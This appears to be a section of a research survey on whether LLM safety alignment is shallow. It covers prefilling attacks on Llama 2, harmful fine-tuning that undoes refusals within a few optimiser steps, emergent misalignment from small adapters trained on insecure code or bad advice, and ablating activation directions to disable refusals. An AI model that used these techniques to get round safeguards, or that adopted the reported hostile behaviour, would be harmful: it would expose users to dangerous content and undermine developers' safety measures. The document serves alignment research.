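| Network depth | How many layers have to change to produce the aligned behaviour? | Train only some layers, or copy activations into them | Which layers changed, but not which changes matter |
| Persistence | How much further training undoes the alignment? | Fine-tune on harmful or harmless data | How far the weights would have to move to return |
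| Breadth | Does the behaviour appear in situations unlike the training data? | Ask unrelated questions | Something, if researchers already know which direction to look for |

A weight measurement can't show token depth because a model uses the same weights for every token it writes. It is more relevant to network depth, since each part of an update belongs to a particular layer. But released updates change all the layers, and a changed layer may contribute nothing to the behaviour being studied. As for persistence, a small distance from the base weights doesn't necessarily mean that alignment is easy to undo, because later training can undo it without reversing the original update. The freezing experiments described earlier suggest that this often happens.

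### The argument from small to shallow

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Alignment training changes the weights only slightly.
2. A slight change can't build new mechanisms, so it can only select among behaviours the base model already has.
3. Selected behaviour is shallow: it affects only the start of an answer, is easy to undo, or appears only in situations like the training data.

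Whether the change is small depends on the measure, as earlier sections showed. Small changes are also not specific to alignment, since Altaf found in control experiments that instruction data has no distinctive effect on an update's singular values.

The premise that slight changes can only select behaviours a model already has is hard to test. Training 13 parameters gave a chat model two thirds of the maths gain from full fine-tuning, so a tiny change can have a large effect. But that change may have worked by selecting a useful behaviour that was already there. There is also no particular update size that separates selecting existing behaviours from building new ones. Wang's rescaling of one layer made the relative size of its update several times larger without changing what the model computed.

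Most of the evidence below concerns the remaining premise, that selection is shallow.

### Safety in the first few tokens

The best-known case for shallow alignment concerns how many tokens of a response alignment affects. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2%, and doing the same with the Gemma base model reduced its rate from 85% to 1%.

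A chat model could therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. To test whether real chat models work this way, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat models at each position in the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more in the first few tokens than later on.

The usual training methods rarely teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Example answers for SFT don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one. In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of the first harmful token to zero and leaves all the later probabilities unchanged. The probability of the whole harmful answer is then zero, but if someone supplies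 the first token, the model is as likely as before to complete the answer.

In a prefilling attack, the model is given the start of a harmful answer and continues from there. Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases when given five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given 40.

The experiment with base models is weaker evidence than the prefilling attack. A model that begins every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" is safe but useless. The hard part of refusing is deciding which requests to refuse, and the researchers made that decision for the base model by supplying the opening. A chat model has to make it while reading the request, before it writes anything. Token depth describes where in the answer the decision appears, so it doesn't show how complex the computation behind the decision is.

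Training for things other than safety can also have its largest effect on early tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with versions trained by RL on maths. The average difference in token probabilities was largest at the beginning of the answer and rose slightly near the end. Early tokens determine what kind of answer follows, so many kinds of training may change them most.

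Token depth also depends on the training data. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. Prefilling attacks then succeeded only 3–5% of the time, and the model's win rate on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from presenting preference data in stages. This reduced the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO did over the first 128 positions, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100.

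Neither experiment required a different model or much longer alignment training. Shallow token depth is therefore a property of common training recipes, and these results don't link it to the size of the update.

### How quickly further training undoes refusals

The same researchers tested how well alignment persisted by fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22% after two optimiser steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. If they used Adam, each step moved a weight by at most about the learning rate, 0.00002. Six steps then moved it by at most about 0.00012, which is under 1% of a weight of 0.015.

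This result, often quoted as proof that alignment is shallow, is strong evidence that alignment does not persist well. But it is also another case of a very small weight change having a large effect on behaviour.

Persistence and token depth also don't always occur together. The model trained on the 256 recovery examples resisted prefilling, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its refusals, though in several cases less completely. Conversely, a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens protected refusals during fine-tuning without making them deeper. It reduced the attack success rate after training on the 100 harmful examples from 89% to 5%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use such a penalty, but the penalty offers no protection once an attacker has the weights and can choose the training method.

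Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason why alignment is fragile. They call it elasticity: a model tends to keep the behaviour it learned from the larger dataset and lose the behaviour it learned from the smaller one. Their theorem considers a large pretraining set D₁, a smaller alignment set D₂, and a much smaller third set D₃ that disturbs the model. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each of the first two sets, which amounts to how badly it predicts them. As D₃ grows, both get worse at rates related by

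dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|.

Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". For Olmo 3, k is roughly 130 based on the token counts given earlier, so alignment would deteriorate about 130 times faster than pretrained behaviour.

The theorem assumes that the model learns the three datasets together, whereas real models learn them one after another by gradient descent. It also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. The formula includes the sizes of the datasets but nothing about the weights, so if it is right, the amount of training data should predict persistence, whatever the norm or rank of the update.

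Two sets of experiments accompany the theorem. To test whether models resist alignment, the researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The gaps ranged from substantial (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two losses in each comparison come from different texts, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict.

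The other experiments tested for a rebound. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. Safety also dropped more steeply at first in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

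Surprisingly, models given more safety training ended up less safe, which simple forgetting doesn't predict. But the unsafe examples taught unsafe behaviour directly, so the experiment can't show whether the models returned to their pretrained behaviour or learned from the new data. The difference matters because a base model is not the same as a model trained to be harmful.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured movement back towards the base model separately from misbehaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on either secure or insecure code, using either adapters or full fine-tuning. In all four cases, its activations moved strongly towards those of the base model, with a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80. Only the adapter trained on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned, so moving back towards the base model isn't enough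 to cause misalignment. Some of the movement was to be expected, because the measured direction includes chat formatting, which none of the training data used.

### Abilities that survive behind a wrapper

Another argument for shallowness is that fine-tuning hides unwanted abilities without removing them. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models trained on artificial tasks usually added a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability, and that a little further training brought the ability back. Andrew Lee and colleagues similarly found that after GPT-2 Medium was trained with DPO to reduce toxicity, the neurons that promote toxic text were still there, but the model had learned to bypass them.

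In the test described earlier, Yang and colleagues also found those neurons nearly intact, but they traced the bypass to small shifts across about half of all MLP neurons. A change that widespread is hard to describe as a thin layer around an untouched model, even if it leaves old abilities intact.

Some of what survives is also useful for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that insert the marker for the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. As a harmful answer gets longer, these activations distinguish it more clearly from harmless text. The signal is much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. A model that continues a prefilled harmful answer may therefore still carry the information that the answer is harmful without using it to choose the next token, and tests of the model's output alone would miss that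 information. The experiments don't show whether the recognition comes from alignment training or pretraining.

The wrapper findings give good reason to doubt that alignment will persist, because a model that still has an ability can start using it again. They are weaker evidence about how broad the alignment is, because a model needs to represent toxic language to identify it. Similarly, a person who knows how to insult others but reliably chooses not to isn't superficially polite.

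### Broad misbehaviour from a small adapter

A small weight update, such as a tiny adapter trained on one topic, can change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it.

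Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced the effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. One of their set-ups used a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it by training a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Betley's insecure code, varying the adapter's rank, and asked it eight unrelated questions 100 times each. The table gives the share of answers that a judging model rated both coherent and misaligned.

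| Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% |

The most restricted update, a low-rank adapter, caused the broadest misalignment. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, whereas training a low-rank adapter strengthens a general tendency to misbehave, which is easier to learn and also produces insecure code. When they penalised the norm of the full fine-tuning update, broad misalignment stayed near zero. The breadth of the effect therefore seems to depend on the limit on the update's rank rather than on its size.

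This pattern is far from universal. The table comes from one run per method. In four further runs, rank-32 adapters averaged 3.4% and full fine-tuning 0.3%, and one of those adapters showed no effect. Learning rate also mattered. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen showed no peak at low rank. Training on openly bad medical advice made the large model broadly misaligned with both the rank-32 adapter (25%) and full fine-tuning (22%). The results show that a small update can have broad effects, but they don't show that smaller updates generally do.

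Drake and Eberstadt also made one of the few weight measurements that bear on breadth. They took the direction in activation space that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and measured how much of each update's energy lay along it. The share was 3.2 to 3.7 times that expected by chance for adapters trained on insecure code, and 1.3 to 1.7 times for secure code and for full fine-tuning. The difference disappeared when they used a direction built without misaligned answers, so the measure works only if researchers already have such answers.

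### Why a small update can reach so far

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for an existing structure that narrow training might use. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice on identical answers, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. He took the four strongest directions of this difference in each of four fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets from different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

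These "persona" directions are mostly distinct from style, since about 82% of their shared core lay outside the directions that separate formal from casual writing and similar contrasts. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45% misaligned answers.

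Nadaf acknowledges that when the directions were removed, the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either. Blocking them may have prevented it from learning much from the bad advice, so their role in spreading the misbehaviour is less certain than the fall to zero suggests. The result from adding the directions doesn't have this problem. All the measurements come from one instruct model, so they don't show whether the persona existed before alignment training. Drake and Eberstadt found that a related direction already separated misaligned from aligned answers in the base version of their model, although recent pretraining data may include text written by aligned models.

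Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven across questions. They predicted how misaligned the answers to each question would become from activations recorded before that fine-tuning, in either the pretrained or the instruct model.

These findings support the idea that a small update selects something the model already has. But they count against concluding that the change is therefore shallow, because the update can select a character that affects answers on many topics. LIMA's hypothesis is about formats, so it doesn't cover a disposition to give reckless advice.

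Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details of the data. Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, so a model can give bad answers to a broad range of innocent questions while its refusals stay mostly intact.

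### A few decisive tokens after RL

Reasoning is another case where a small change has a large effect. RL usually changes the weights very little, as noted earlier, and Meng and colleagues measured how much it changes the model's output. They compared Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities before and after RL at each position in answers to AIME 2024 competition problems. The probabilities were almost the same at over 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, and at over 83% after training with DAPO, a method that allows larger changes.

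One model then wrote the answer, and the other model's choices replaced its tokens wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that actually changed, with their share of the answer in brackets.

| RL method | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | RL tokens that lifted the base model to RL level | Base tokens that cut the RL model to base level |
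|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8% | 26% | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
| DAPO | 8% | 45% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |

Most of the tokens that RL moved to first place were already ranked high by the base model. At positions where the models clearly differed, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. With DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model. SFT on 42,000 reasoning examples changed the probabilities at many more positions and promoted more tokens that the base model had ranked far down.

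Advocates of the superficial view can fairly say that RL mostly reorders options the base model already considered, but the experiment needed the trained RL model at every step, both to find the important positions and to choose the replacements. Detecting where an argument is about to go wrong may be the entire skill. A chess player who wins five times as often after changing four moves in a hundred has learned something nontrivial. Sparse changes in the output are also weak evidence of how much of the network produces them, and Meng and colleagues did not test refusals.

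### Where the activations change

Activation studies address network depth more directly than weight measurements do, but they have their own pitfalls. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the instruct version of Llama 3.2 1B into its base version, one layer at a time, and measured how strongly the base model then preferred the better answer in 80 human preference pairs. The middle layers had the largest effect. A regression meant to pick out a few important layers selected only layer 8 of the model's 16 layers. At layer 9, copying the activations along just four directions worked as well as copying the full activations.

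This is weak evidence that alignment sits in a few layers. As in other patching tests, the copied activations carry the effects of earlier layers, so the test can't locate the weights responsible. The regression coefficient for layer 8 is negative, so pairs with a larger change in activations there tended to show a smaller gain, which is odd if that layer drives the gain. Chaudhury also says in one place that the model was trained with DPO and in another that it was trained with SFT, and gives the share of variation in the four directions as both 15% and 98.6%.

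Another problem arises when a study gives base and chat models different input formats. Chat models normally receive a request inside a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, while base models receive plain text. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that the difference in activations then reflects formatting as well as alignment. Nakamura collected the change in activations on 200 harmful requests and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of its energy. Giving both models the same template cut the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

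| Model | Directions, different formats | Directions, same template | Same template, average change removed | Refusals before and after removing three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 46 | 12 | 78 | 97%, 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 34 | 17 | 76 | 99%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 34 | 16 | 80 | 96%, 54% |

With only 200 requests, the count could never exceed 200, so comparing the corrected counts with the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions of the activations exaggerates how small they are. Much of the concentration comes from one average change that all the requests share, and harmless requests share much of it too. When Nakamura subtracted that average, the count rose to nearly 80.

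A low rank does not show that safety training is shallow. Ordinary contrasts, such as English versus French text, also gave low counts, only about two to three times those for safety. Nakamura notes that the measure does not show the depth of the computation, since a complicated process spread over many layers can still deliver its result along a few directions. He trained two versions of a small test network whose safety changes had the same effective rank. One still followed its safety rule after he removed 80 of its 128 directions, while the other followed it only 10% of the time after he removed 40.

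Removing directions from a model's activations is a better test than counting them. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94–99%, so the three selected ones matter for refusing, decisively in Gemma and much less in Llama. But this result concerns only the point where refusal becomes visible in the activations, and the model may recognise harmful requests elsewhere.

### The best case for each reading

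The strongest case that alignment is superficial doesn't rely on the size of the update. Base models already contain the abilities, the refusal style and perhaps the personas that chat models display, and the work on task complexity showed that very short programs can bring out some of these abilities. Chat models' refusals depend heavily on the opening words of the response. A handful of training steps removes the refusals, and the harmful abilities are still there afterwards. Removing a few percent of the weights can also disable refusals in some models. On this view, alignment training sets a switch that may control a great deal of the model's behavior, but that anyone with the weights can flip back with little effort.

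Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the word "superficial". Training that only selects among a model's existing dispositions can determine how it behaves on thousands of unrelated questions, and training that only changes which plausible tokens it chooses can multiply its success at competition maths. Alignment is easy to reverse, which is a weakness, but the same may be true of fine-tuning in general, since a few thousand examples can also turn a well-behaved model into a reckless one. The token-depth results also show that developers can deepen at least one aspect of alignment by changing the training data, which would be hard to explain if alignment were shallow by nature.

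The critics' case is also incomplete, because the small adapters that changed behaviour far beyond their training topic spread misbehaviour, and good behaviour may not spread as easily. Researchers could test this directly by training matching small adapters on narrow examples of careful, honest conduct, with answers of the same length, and measuring whether the model becomes more careful and honest on unrelated questions, under prefilling and after further fine-tuning. To find out whether size matters, they could also scale the updates to the same norm and check whether the differences in depth remain.
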